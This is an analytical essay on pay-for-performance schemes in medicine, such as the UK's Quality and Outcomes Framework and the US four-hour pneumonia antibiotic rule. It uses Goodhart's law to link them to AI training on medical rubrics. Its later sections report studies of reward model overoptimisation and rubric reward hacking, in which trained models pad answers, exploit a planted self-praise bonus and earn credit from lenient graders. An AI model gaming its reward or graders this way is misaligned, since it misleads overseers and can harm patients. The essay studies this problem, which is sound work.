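The largest experiment was the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the United Kingdom introduced in general practice in April 2004. It tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to more than 100 indicators, mostly about managing chronic disease. An average practice could earn up to £41,250 for clinical care in the first year and £68,750 in the second, according to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*. Practices collected nearly 97% of the available points, so the government paid more than it had expected.

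In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the programme's effects. For 11 of the studies, they could project the pre-payment trend forward and compare it with the recorded results. The table gives the median difference between the two, in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
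|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex process, such as eye screening in diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate result, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment or vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| All paid indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |

Recorded care improved quickly, but after three years most of it was about where the earlier trend would have taken it. That comparison may somewhat understate QOF's effect, because British general practice was already improving fast in 2004, thanks to national guidelines and other programmes, and nobody knows whether it would have kept up the same pace. For some indicators, the projected trend passed 100%, so Ho and colleagues had to leave them out. Ignoring the trend would still be a worse mistake. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled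 Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* highlights a study with seven years of monthly data on 400,000 patients with high blood pressure. The share of patients starting treatment was rising slowly before QOF, and the payments had no detectable effect on it.

### Deaths in the real and the synthetic UK

Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance*, asked whether QOF reduced deaths among people under 75 from the diseases it targeted, including heart disease, stroke, diabetes and asthma. QOF covered the whole country at once, so they had to compare the UK with other countries. British mortality had been higher than average and was falling faster, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They used the synthetic control method instead, applying it to countries rather than hospitals.

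The synthetic UK was about 25% Ireland, 17% the United States, 16% Australia, 12% South Korea and 11% Chile, with smaller shares of six other countries. The mixture was meant only to reproduce British death rates from 1994 to 2003, along with income, unemployment, inequality and the type of health system. It matched the death rates almost exactly.

In the seven years after QOF began, mortality from the targeted diseases was 3.7 per 100,000 lower in the real UK than in the synthetic one, with a confidence interval from 8.2 lower to 0.8 higher. An ordinary comparison with all 27 countries would have given a reduction of 12.8, most of which was the continuation of Britain's earlier trend. The researchers used a permutation test to judge how easily chance could produce such a result. They treated each of the other countries as if it had introduced the scheme and checked how often an equally striking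 effect appeared.

A result that misses statistical significance doesn't show that the benefit was zero. If the reduction of 3.7 per 100,000 were real, it would amount to roughly 2,000 deaths prevented each year. Advocates had reason to hope for much more, since an earlier calculation from trial results had suggested a reduction of 11 per 100,000. The interval above excludes 11, but a more conventional test gives a much wider interval, from 23 lower to 16 higher, which rules out very little. The same study found that mortality from untargeted causes was 11.6 per 100,000 higher than in the synthetic UK, again not significantly. The University of York's press release *Incentives paid to general practitioners to improve health care have little impact* (2016) described this as an increase in deaths, but mortality from these causes was falling, only more slowly than in the synthetic UK.

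QOF cost £5.86 billion in those seven years, not counting administration and computer systems. An effect too small to distinguish from chance is disappointing for that much money.

In *Investigating the relationship between quality of primary care and premature mortality*, Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues compared QOF scores with death rates in 32,482 English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people each. They found no meaningful relationship, whether they used the scores themselves, changes in the scores, or deaths up to three years later. Poverty predicted mortality far better than anything in QOF. About 80% of the neighbourhoods contained no practice, so the researchers estimated the quality of care there from nearby practices, which added noise that could hide a weak link. They also had no data from the first two years, when scores rose fastest.

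The results for hospital admissions were better. Ho and colleagues describe a national study of emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent. By QOF's third year, admissions for the conditions it covered had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions. Other policies had the same aim, so QOF may not account for the whole fall. Still, avoiding a hospital stay is a real benefit to a patient, and it would not show up in a study that counts only deaths.

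### Care that nobody paid for

When time is limited, spending more of it on paid tasks leaves less for everything else. Tim Doran and colleagues (2011) tracked 19 indicators that QOF never paid for. These indicators stayed on trend in the first year, according to Ho and colleagues, and were 1.9 points below it after three years. Almost all of the decline came from simple processes, which fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed.

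Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) reviewed patients' notes and surveyed patients before and after QOF began. Recorded care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before in the first year, but care for heart disease did not, and none of the three improved between the first and third years. Patients also reported seeing their usual doctor slightly less often, which no QOF indicator measured. In interviews, many practice staff said that the indicators drew attention away from patients' own concerns.

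These harms look modest next to the first-year gains, and some studies found the reverse, with practices extending a paid activity to patients for whom they received no payment. But 19 indicators cover very little of what a family doctor does, and there were few records for measuring the rest.

### When the payments stopped

Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) studied 12 indicators that England dropped from QOF in 2014. Recorded performance on all 12 fell within a year, with the largest falls for health advice. In 2016 Scotland ended all QOF payments but kept collecting some of the data, while England continued to pay. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators.

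| Indicator | Scotland relative to England after three years |
|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | −40.2 points |
| Foot screening in diabetes | −22.8 points |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90, in five conditions | −10.4 to −18.5 points |
| Blood sugar at or below target, three targets | −2.1 to −5.0 points |
| Influenza vaccination, in four conditions | −2.4 to −3.9 points (not significant) |
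| Anti-clotting drugs in coronary heart disease | −1.4 points (not significant) |

The size of the fall depends on how the data reach the record. A practice's computer stores prescriptions and laboratory results automatically, and those indicators barely changed. A doctor who measures blood pressure can enter it as a number, which counts towards the score, or mention it in free text, which does not. Under QOF, a missing reading also counted as a failure to control the patient's blood pressure. The care plan was a tick box, with no check on the plan's quality. Much of the apparent collapse in Scotland was therefore probably a drop in recording, and if so, some of the improvement in 2004 was only better recording. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care.

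Some of the change was in the care itself, not just in how it was recorded. A foot examination takes time, and a busy practice may well do fewer if it isn't paid for them. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks on people with serious mental illness changed as soon as England removed the payment, and again when England restored it. One of those checks was for cholesterol, which requires a blood test, so record-keeping alone can't easily explain the change.

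In Tower Hamlets, a borough of east London, 29 of 36 practices left QOF without losing money and joined a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found that the practices' QOF performance fell only slightly, which suggests that withdrawing payments does less damage when something else replaces them.

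### Why better scores did so little for patients

Reviews of these schemes have repeatedly found that incentives generally improve the targeted care, but have found little evidence of better patient outcomes. Doran, Maurer and Ryan describe one such overview, which covered 32 studies. *From Volume to Value*, a review of payments for preventive care, found the same pattern. Researchers disagree about the reason.

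Premier's evaluators favoured the explanation that the bonuses were too small. Arnold Epstein, the senior author of the mortality study, blamed both the size of the incentives and the choice of targets in Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012). In Premier, hospitals that could earn larger bonuses improved their adherence more. But the mortality study, in a passage quoted by PNHP, found no significantly greater effect on deaths at those hospitals, and QOF put a quarter of doctors' income at stake without a clear effect on mortality. Larger payments have increased adherence, at least for a time, without reliably reducing deaths.

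High starting scores help explain why some gains were small. In Premier's first two years, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest initial adherence improved by 16.1%, and the fifth with the highest by 1.9%. Some of that gap would have appeared without any payment, since unusually low scores tend to rebound. In QOF, indicators that started lower also gained more in the first year, after allowing for earlier trends (correlation −0.77).

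The measures were also a poor guide to health. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared QOF's payments for 28 clinical indicators with their expected health benefit and found no relationship. A practice maximising its income therefore had no particular reason to start with the care that saves the most lives. Kontopantelis and colleagues add that some targets may have been wrong, and mention trial evidence that very tight control of blood sugar can increase deaths. But poor measures cannot be the full explanation, because trials link 25 of QOF's indicators to lower mortality.

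Delay is a less convincing explanation for the lack of improvement in outcomes. Treatments for heart attacks and pneumonia affect survival within days, so 30-day mortality was a fair test of the hospital schemes. Delay is more plausible for chronic disease, but Ryan and colleagues note that drugs and healthier habits can reduce deaths from heart disease within a few years, and they followed the UK for seven years.

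The simplest explanation is that the schemes did not change care very much. Part of what evaluators recorded as better care was better record-keeping. QOF's lasting gain on treatments and vaccinations was about three percentage points, and the largest gains among these were all in influenza vaccination. If three more patients in every 100 received a treatment that prevents two deaths per 100 patients, mortality would fall by only 0.06 percentage points, which no plausible evaluation could detect.

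This makes the null results less discouraging for AI, because training can raise a model's adherence much further than money raised doctors'. GUIDER gained 30 points on its cancer guideline test, though on exam questions rather than in a clinic. If an assistant led 30 more patients in every 100 to receive the same life-saving treatment, mortality would fall by 0.6 points, which a large study could detect. But a gain that large is possible only where many patients aren't already receiving the treatment. American hospitals were already giving most of the measured heart attack care by 2008, so an assistant that recommended it perfectly would have had few patients left to help. There is far more room for improvement in alcohol dependence, where the American and Australian surveys found patients receiving 10% to 13% of recommended care.

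## How optimising an adherence score can harm care

The payment schemes in Britain and America mostly changed care too little to affect patients' health much, but stronger pressure on a score can make care worse. One of the best-documented cases is an American measure that required hospitals to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival.

### The four-hour antibiotic rule

The evidence for the time-to-antibiotics measure came from two non-randomised studies of Medicare records, according to *The Measurement of Time to Antibiotics for Admitted Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Pines, 2009). In these studies, patients who received antibiotics within four or eight hours of arrival were more likely to survive. A 2003 guideline advised treating patients with possible pneumonia within four hours. The following year, Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits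 American hospitals, made this a quality standard that affected payment, according to *Revised Empiric Treatment IDSA/ATS Guidelines for CAP*. The previous limit was eight hours, and NEJM Clinician called the reduction inexplicable.

Doctors often delay antibiotics because they do not yet know what is wrong. Miller's summary for American family doctors describes two studies of delayed treatment for pneumonia. Patients who waited longer were more likely to have normal oxygen levels and a clear chest X-ray, or to be old, confused and without a fever. Age and confusion also make death from pneumonia more likely, so they may explain part of the link between delay and death.

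The rule gave hospitals a reason to treat patients before doctors were sure of the diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and breathlessness, 30 of them have pneumonia, and doctors can confirm 20 of those cases within four hours. If they treat only those 20, the hospital scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. If they also give antibiotics to 40 patients they are unsure about, including the remaining ten with pneumonia, the score rises to 100%. Thirty people then take antibiotics they did not need, but this does not lower the score because it covers only patients with pneumonia.

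Hospitals did respond in roughly this way. In a 2006 survey that Pines describes, 37% of the academic emergency departments that replied had policies of giving antibiotics before the X-ray result, and 41% moved patients with suspected pneumonia ahead of others. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) and *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues) each compared diagnoses before and after the rule, using a few hundred patients. The first studied one community hospital.

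| Patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met set criteria for pneumonia at discharge (Welker and colleagues) | 62.0% | 53.9% |
| Had pneumonia as the final diagnosis (Kanwar and colleagues) | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Had no abnormality on the X-ray (Kanwar and colleagues) | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Received antibiotics within four hours (Kanwar and colleagues) | 54% | 66% |

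Kanwar and colleagues found no difference in mortality. At Welker's hospital, diagnosis became less accurate but treatment did not become noticeably faster, as the average wait for antibiotics was under three hours in both periods. The share of patients who did not meet the criteria for pneumonia at discharge rose from 38% to 46%, an increase of about a fifth. American Medical News (2008) misread an odds ratio when it reported that doctors had become "39% more likely to misdiagnose" pneumonia.

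Some of the patients harmed did not have pneumonia. Hospitals in the Premier scheme with better antibiotic timing also gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease, which antibiotics do not treat. American Medical News also mentions a study that linked antibiotic overuse under the measure to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

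In national data on 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in about a tenth of cases both before and after hospitals began publishing their scores. The misdiagnosis found in other studies may therefore reflect an unusually strong reaction at the hospitals studied, or other changes there over the same period.

Medicare and the Joint Commission later extended the limit to six hours. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) describes this as a response to the criticism that the rule rushed doctors who were still uncertain. But *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* points out that there was little evidence for any particular time limit. In 2009 the American Academy of Emergency Medicine recommended dropping the measure. Pines, who wrote his review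 for the academy, disclosed that he had written one of the studies he reviewed.

### Four ways a score and its goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which often occur together.

A measure M usually equals the goal G plus some error, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects favourable errors. This is regressional Goodhart. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow the normal curve, and the error averages zero, then

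> expected G = average + (M − average) × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(error))

Suppose hospitals record a flu vaccination for 70% of their older patients on average, and half of the variance between hospitals comes from how well they keep notes. A hospital that scores 90% has then probably vaccinated about 80%. It is still a better choice than an average hospital, so this effect, a form of regressional Goodhart, exaggerates the hospital's lead but does not make the score harmful to use. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a higher score can mean a worse result among the top scorers if very large errors in the score are more common than very large differences in the goal.

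Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. The ACCORD trial did this with blood sugar, and more patients died. Adherence can be pushed to an extreme too. Today's Hospitalist's *A reality check for a widely-used performance measure* (2006) observed that the new quality measures implied doctors should meet their targets 100% of the time. A hospital that raises prompt antibiotic treatment from 60% to 80% may be treating obvious cases sooner, but to get from 95% to 100% it has to treat doubtful cases. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* recommends acceptable bands of performance for some measures instead of a 100% target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

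In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever connected it to the goal. If quick antibiotics are partly a sign of a well-run emergency department, giving them faster will not make a department well run. In a British study that Pines reviews, a campaign at one site raised the share of patients who received appropriate antibiotics within four hours from 33% to 56%, while a comparison site went from 32% to 36%. Survival did not change at either site, which is consistent with causal Goodhart, although the study may have missed a small benefit.

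Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Medicare wanted patients to recover. Hospitals wanted that too, but they also wanted good published scores and full payment. Giving antibiotics before the X-ray result helped hospitals get the scores and payment, whether or not it helped patients recover. When incentives create this problem, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

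These mechanisms need different remedies. Better record checks would make the vaccination ranking more accurate, but they would not have prevented any deaths in ACCORD, because the laboratory measured blood sugar correctly.

### Measured and unmeasured care

Optimising a score can do harm even if the score is accurate and nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better with weak rewards or none.

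Suppose a doctor has ten units of attention to divide between measured care, a, and unmeasured care, u. Each kind of care has diminishing returns:

> benefit to patients = √a + √u, where a + u = 10
>
> score = a

| Measured care (the score) | Unmeasured care | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best, because at that point one more unit of either kind of care would add the same benefit. A doctor who starts there and maximises the score doubles it from 5 to 10 but reduces the benefit by 29%. The last step, from 9 to 10, reduces the benefit by 0.84, more than all the earlier steps from 5 to 9 combined.

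The same table also supports incentives, since a doctor who gives measured care only 2 units helps patients by raising that to 5. In the UK, the neglect of unpaid care was small compared with the first-year gains. Payment might also make the doctor work harder. But if all the effort went into measured care, total attention would have to double, to 20 units, just to bring the benefit back to 4.47.

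In an emergency department, a nurse who attends to one patient leaves another waiting. *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) accepted that early antibiotics were associated with better results even after adjustment for severity, but warned that treating pneumonia faster could delay care for other patients.

### Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, built a computer simulation, Medi-Sim, in which teams of doctors respond to payment rules. Each team can change how it codes patients for billing, whom it accepts, whom it delays, how much effort it makes and how it uses scarce resources. Its score is a weighted combination:

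> score = w₁ × health − w₂ × waiting − w₃ × rejections − w₄ × cost

This score includes patients' true health, which real scores seldom do, and it does not measure adherence. Even so, when teams gave equal weight to money and quality, the correlation between the score and true health was −0.659. A team that treats complicated patients may greatly improve their health and still lose points for cost and waiting. With equal weights, the teams rarely rejected simple patients or inflated bills, but they delayed 29% of complicated patients, compared with 1% of simple ones.

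The scoring formula created a misalignment even without a bonus, and bigger bonuses made it worse. The correlation fell from −0.447 with no bonus to −0.839 with the largest. When the simulated authorities audited bills more often, teams inflated their bills less but picked more of the easy patients.

Medi-Sim shows that a plausible score can be negatively correlated with health, but not how often this happens, because its patients are synthetic and its teams follow behaviour rules that the researchers wrote. The paper is also inconsistent about where the problem is worst. According to the main text, it is worst when teams give money and quality equal weight. In an appendix, however, the correlation is most negative, down to −0.80, when teams give quality little weight, near zero through much of the middle range, and positive only when they give quality a high weight.

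### Over-optimised rewards in AI

AI researchers can observe the same divergence under controlled conditions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers at the time often trained language models to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

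The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score closely followed

> true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly exploitation reduces that rate. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because it never makes the true score decrease.

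Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, so the pattern does not depend on having a reward model.

### Medical models that exploit rubrics

Several experiments in 2026 tested rubrics as rewards for medical answers. Kaul and Khurshid's audit of HealthBench Professional showed that, in practice, scoring answers with rubrics is close to scoring them on guideline adherence.

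*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics that add up the points for each criterion. The researchers then scored its answers for coverage, which is the share of rubric points earned on HealthBench. They also scored appropriateness, using separate criteria that doctors wrote and the training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

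| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on summed criteria was told only that a baby had a fever. It wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

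The researchers could predict this from the reward alone. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, edited them and scored them again. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size of change as harmless rewording produced. A reminder to drink water can receive the same reward as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and is much easier to produce.

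Grouping the criteria helps because an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and even ProRubric left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. A model that imitated sample answers from the same collection reached 66.3. The damage therefore came from using the medical content as a summed reward, not from the content itself.

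Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the grader as well as the rubric. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which a model had newly begun to earn credit. With a weak grader, the share of new credit that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine. A common error was giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

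Using a better grader did not solve the problem. When the three checking models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the better grader to the original on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' contents caused this, because about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something and only 9% for being accurate or leaving something out.

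*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to the addition instead. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the addition clearly matters. Mahmoud's explanation could still account for much of the remaining two-thirds.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in the grader to see how a model finds them. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader also gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format, probably because it seldom produced that format by chance. It was quickest to exploit weaknesses that tended to coincide with good answers.

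All three experiments used fairly small models and relied mainly on other models as judges, so none of them measured harm to a patient. They also tested long answers, whereas a reward like MedGuideX's checks a single recommended action and gives no points for padding. A model could still exploit a mistake in the rule itself.

Other explanations can also fit a medical model's failings. *IatroBench* (2026) found that models rarely make harmful statements but leave out help that patients need, as one would expect if training penalised harmful statements and ignored omissions. However, its researchers could not observe the training, and they wrongly predicted that more intensive safety training would go with a larger gap.

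### Paid clinicians and trained models

Holmström and Milgrom's argument, in its original form, applies poorly to a language model, which has no income to protect, does not get tired and does not leave one patient waiting while it treats another. A related problem remains because the reader's attention is limited. If a model adds 20 correct but minor points, they take up the reader's time, and the reader may miss the one urgent instruction. Training can also erode whatever the reward ignores, as it did with factual correctness, even though being accurate takes the model no extra time.

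A model can also learn to game a score without any motive, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that scored well for a bad reason. A hospital manager has to think of a loophole, persuade staff to use it and perhaps overcome their objections. Training also applies the score far more often than a payment scheme does. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lasted 300 steps and used 512 graded answers per step, or about 154,000 in all, while a Premier hospital had one bonus a year to aim for. The small effects of payment schemes, good and bad, are therefore a poor guide to what training will do.

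Doctors can also recognise a rule that makes no sense, such as the lung cancer measure that counted untreated patients as adherent. A model may have learned from other training that untreated cancer is bad, but rewarding it for adherence would do nothing to preserve that knowledge.

Records can improve without care improving, and this problem applies to AI assistants in almost the same form. A grader sees only text, and a model can mention a drug interaction far more easily than it can work out whether the interaction matters for a particular patient.

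A flaw in a widely used assistant is more dangerous than one emergency department's bad policy, because it affects patients everywhere at once rather than in a single department, but it is also easier to correct. Developers can test a model before anyone relies on it and return to an earlier version if it gets worse. The four-hour rule was in force for years before it was revised. In the rubric experiment, by contrast, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps, and anyone who checked it could have stopped training then.

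Such a check works only if it measures something the reward does not. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model on surface features of its answers, and accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine. A warning score designed to detect the problem also failed, because it relied on some of the same features as the reward.

The most direct lesson from the four-hour rule comes from *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, which advises caution in applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. MedGuideX's training questions present the facts that its rules depend on as already established. A real patient arrives with chest pain or a cough, and an assistant trained only on cases where pneumonia is a given may recommend antibiotics before anyone knows whether the patient has pneumonia.

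## Patients whom the guideline does not fit

Even when the diagnosis is certain, a guideline can give the wrong advice for a particular patient. The patient may have several diseases, be too frail or too near death to benefit, take a drug that interacts badly with the recommended one, or not want the treatment. Departing from the guideline is justified when doing so is better for such a patient, but a score based on the guideline's text counts the departure as a mistake unless the text lists the exception.

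### Five guidelines for one patient

Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, but in 1999 almost half of Medicare patients aged 65 or older had at least three chronic conditions. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline for one such patient. They invented a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), all of moderate severity. They kept her treatment as simple and cheap as they could, choosing generic drugs, infrequent doses and drugs that served more than one condition. Her day would look like this:

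| Time | Drugs | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 am | Inhaler; once a week, alendronate for her bones | Check feet and blood sugar; sit upright for 30 minutes after alendronate |
| 8 am | Calcium with vitamin D, two blood pressure drugs, two diabetes drugs, aspirin, naproxen, omeprazole | Breakfast, within rules on salt, fat and cholesterol |
| 1 pm | Inhaler, calcium with vitamin D | Lunch an hour earlier, same rules |
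| 7 pm | Inhaler, calcium with vitamin D, a diabetes drug, a statin, naproxen | Dinner, same rules |
| 11 pm | Inhaler | |

That makes 12 drugs and 19 doses a day, if she also uses a second inhaler twice for breathlessness. Without insurance the drugs would have cost her $406 a month. Almost a quarter of that, $94, would have been for omeprazole, the most expensive drug, which protects her stomach from the side effects of naproxen, an $11 painkiller.

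The recommendations also conflict. Naproxen, for her arthritis, can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. It also makes bleeding more likely when combined with the aspirin she takes because of her diabetes. The diuretic may make one of her diabetes drugs less effective. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline advises against it for some patients with advanced nerve damage in their feet.

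This plan would earn her doctor full marks on all five guidelines. A doctor who stopped the naproxen to protect her blood pressure, and the omeprazole with it, could lose points for arthritis care and gain none for avoiding the interactions. The overall score adds up the scores for each disease and leaves out the total burden on the patient. Boyd and colleagues warned that payment schemes built this way could turn such patients into "medical hot potatoes", whom doctors avoid because they lower the score. Excluding these patients from the score is fairer to the doctor but removes the incentive to improve their care.

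The exercise shows that nobody had checked whether the combination of 12 drugs would help the woman. Most of the drugs might well have helped her, and because she is hypothetical, there are no outcomes to show that she would have been worse off.

The guidelines are also twenty years old. According to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, from a working group of guideline developers that Boyd first chaired, several guidelines now address patients with multiple diseases. Progress was slow at first. Of the 16 guidelines from 2004 to 2009 that *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* examined, 15 gave specific advice for patients with one additional disease, three for patients with two, and one for patients with more than two.

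Writing more guidelines can't solve this completely. The working group mentions thousands of possible combinations of diseases, and the 15 common chronic diseases that Boyd and colleagues started from can form 3,003 different sets of five. No one will run trials for each set, so a doctor or an AI assistant has to reason about most of these patients from evidence on other people.

### Frailty, time and the patient's wishes

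Many treatments have immediate side effects and delayed benefits. Suppose a drug causes dizziness from the first week but prevents complications only after five years. A patient who is likely to live for another three years would get the dizziness but not the benefit. Of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed, only the diabetes guideline compared the time a treatment takes to work with the patient's life expectancy.

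Trials give doctors little help with older patients. *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines recommendations about primary cardiovascular disease prevention* notes that investigators have generally excluded older people, and that those they did enrol were fitter than most people their age. Trials also often fail to measure what older patients may care about most, such as living independently.

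Guidelines also give doctors more help with starting drugs than with stopping them. In studies reviewed in *Deprescribing medications for older adults in the primary care context*, family doctors complained that guidelines encouraged them to keep prescribing and did not explain when to discontinue a drug. An AI model that learned only from rules of the form "if this condition, then this drug" would have rules for adding drugs but none for removing them.

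A guideline can also be wrong for a patient whose clinical facts all match the trials, because of what the patient wants. Two women with identical medical records may reasonably choose different treatments if one wants to live as long as possible and the other mainly wants to avoid falls and hospital visits. A function that maps clinical facts to an action must give both women the same answer, so the reward favours the wrong treatment for one of them. Seven of Boyd's nine guidelines mentioned patients' preferences, but often without explaining what a doctor should do about them, and none discussed when to give up a long-term benefit for a better life now.

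### The diuretic case

Kaul and Khurshid entered the details of a patient from a published case report into OpenEvidence, a question-answering service, and its answer missed a drug side effect.

The patient was 87 and had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), heart failure, high blood pressure and low potassium. Her ankles were swollen, she was unsteady on her feet, and she did not reliably take her medicines. A new scan showed her heart pumping much less strongly than before. Her drugs included diltiazem, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure but can make the legs swell. She took furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. It drains potassium from the body, which worsened her deficiency, and she also took potassium tablets.

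A prescribing cascade begins when someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it. *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error* describes cascades as common and often unrecognised, particularly in older adults, and as a cause of further illness and hospital admissions.

| | Treating physician | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Stopped, with losartan in its place | No instruction to stop it |
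| Furosemide | Dose reduced | Dose doubled or more |
| Metoprolol | Changed to a once-daily form, to reduce the number of pills | Once-daily form suggested, for other reasons |
| Further drugs | None | Two added and a third to consider |

The physician's plan treated both the heart condition and the swelling successfully. OpenEvidence labeled its plan "guideline-directed", and most of it does follow heart failure guidelines. But the plan treated the swelling as a symptom of the disease and added more pills for a woman who already had trouble taking hers.

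Kaul and Khurshid seem only partly right to blame the guidelines, which do not handle problems that depend on the order in which a patient acquired her drugs, or that require a doctor to undo an earlier step. They put the same question to ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also relied on heart failure guidance and on drug safety labels. It recommended stopping or tapering diltiazem, because such drugs can make a weakened heart worse. It also advised once-daily medicines where possible and warned against raising the diuretic aggressively. OpenEvidence's worst omission was therefore a failure to apply available safety advice, which closer adherence would have corrected. Like OpenEvidence, ChatGPT for Clinicians did not conclude that diltiazem had caused the swelling and that the furosemide could therefore be reduced. A third product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, suggested temporarily increasing the furosemide.

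The case involves a single patient, and nobody knows how she would have done on the other plan. Kaul and Khurshid also looked for examples in which guideline-based answers fail, so the case cannot show how often they do. But the underlying mistake is not rare. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced* followed 1.2 million patients who started a dihydropyridine, a type of blood pressure drug related to diltiazem. More of them later started a diuretic like furosemide than worsening blood pressure or general trends could explain, especially among those on high doses.

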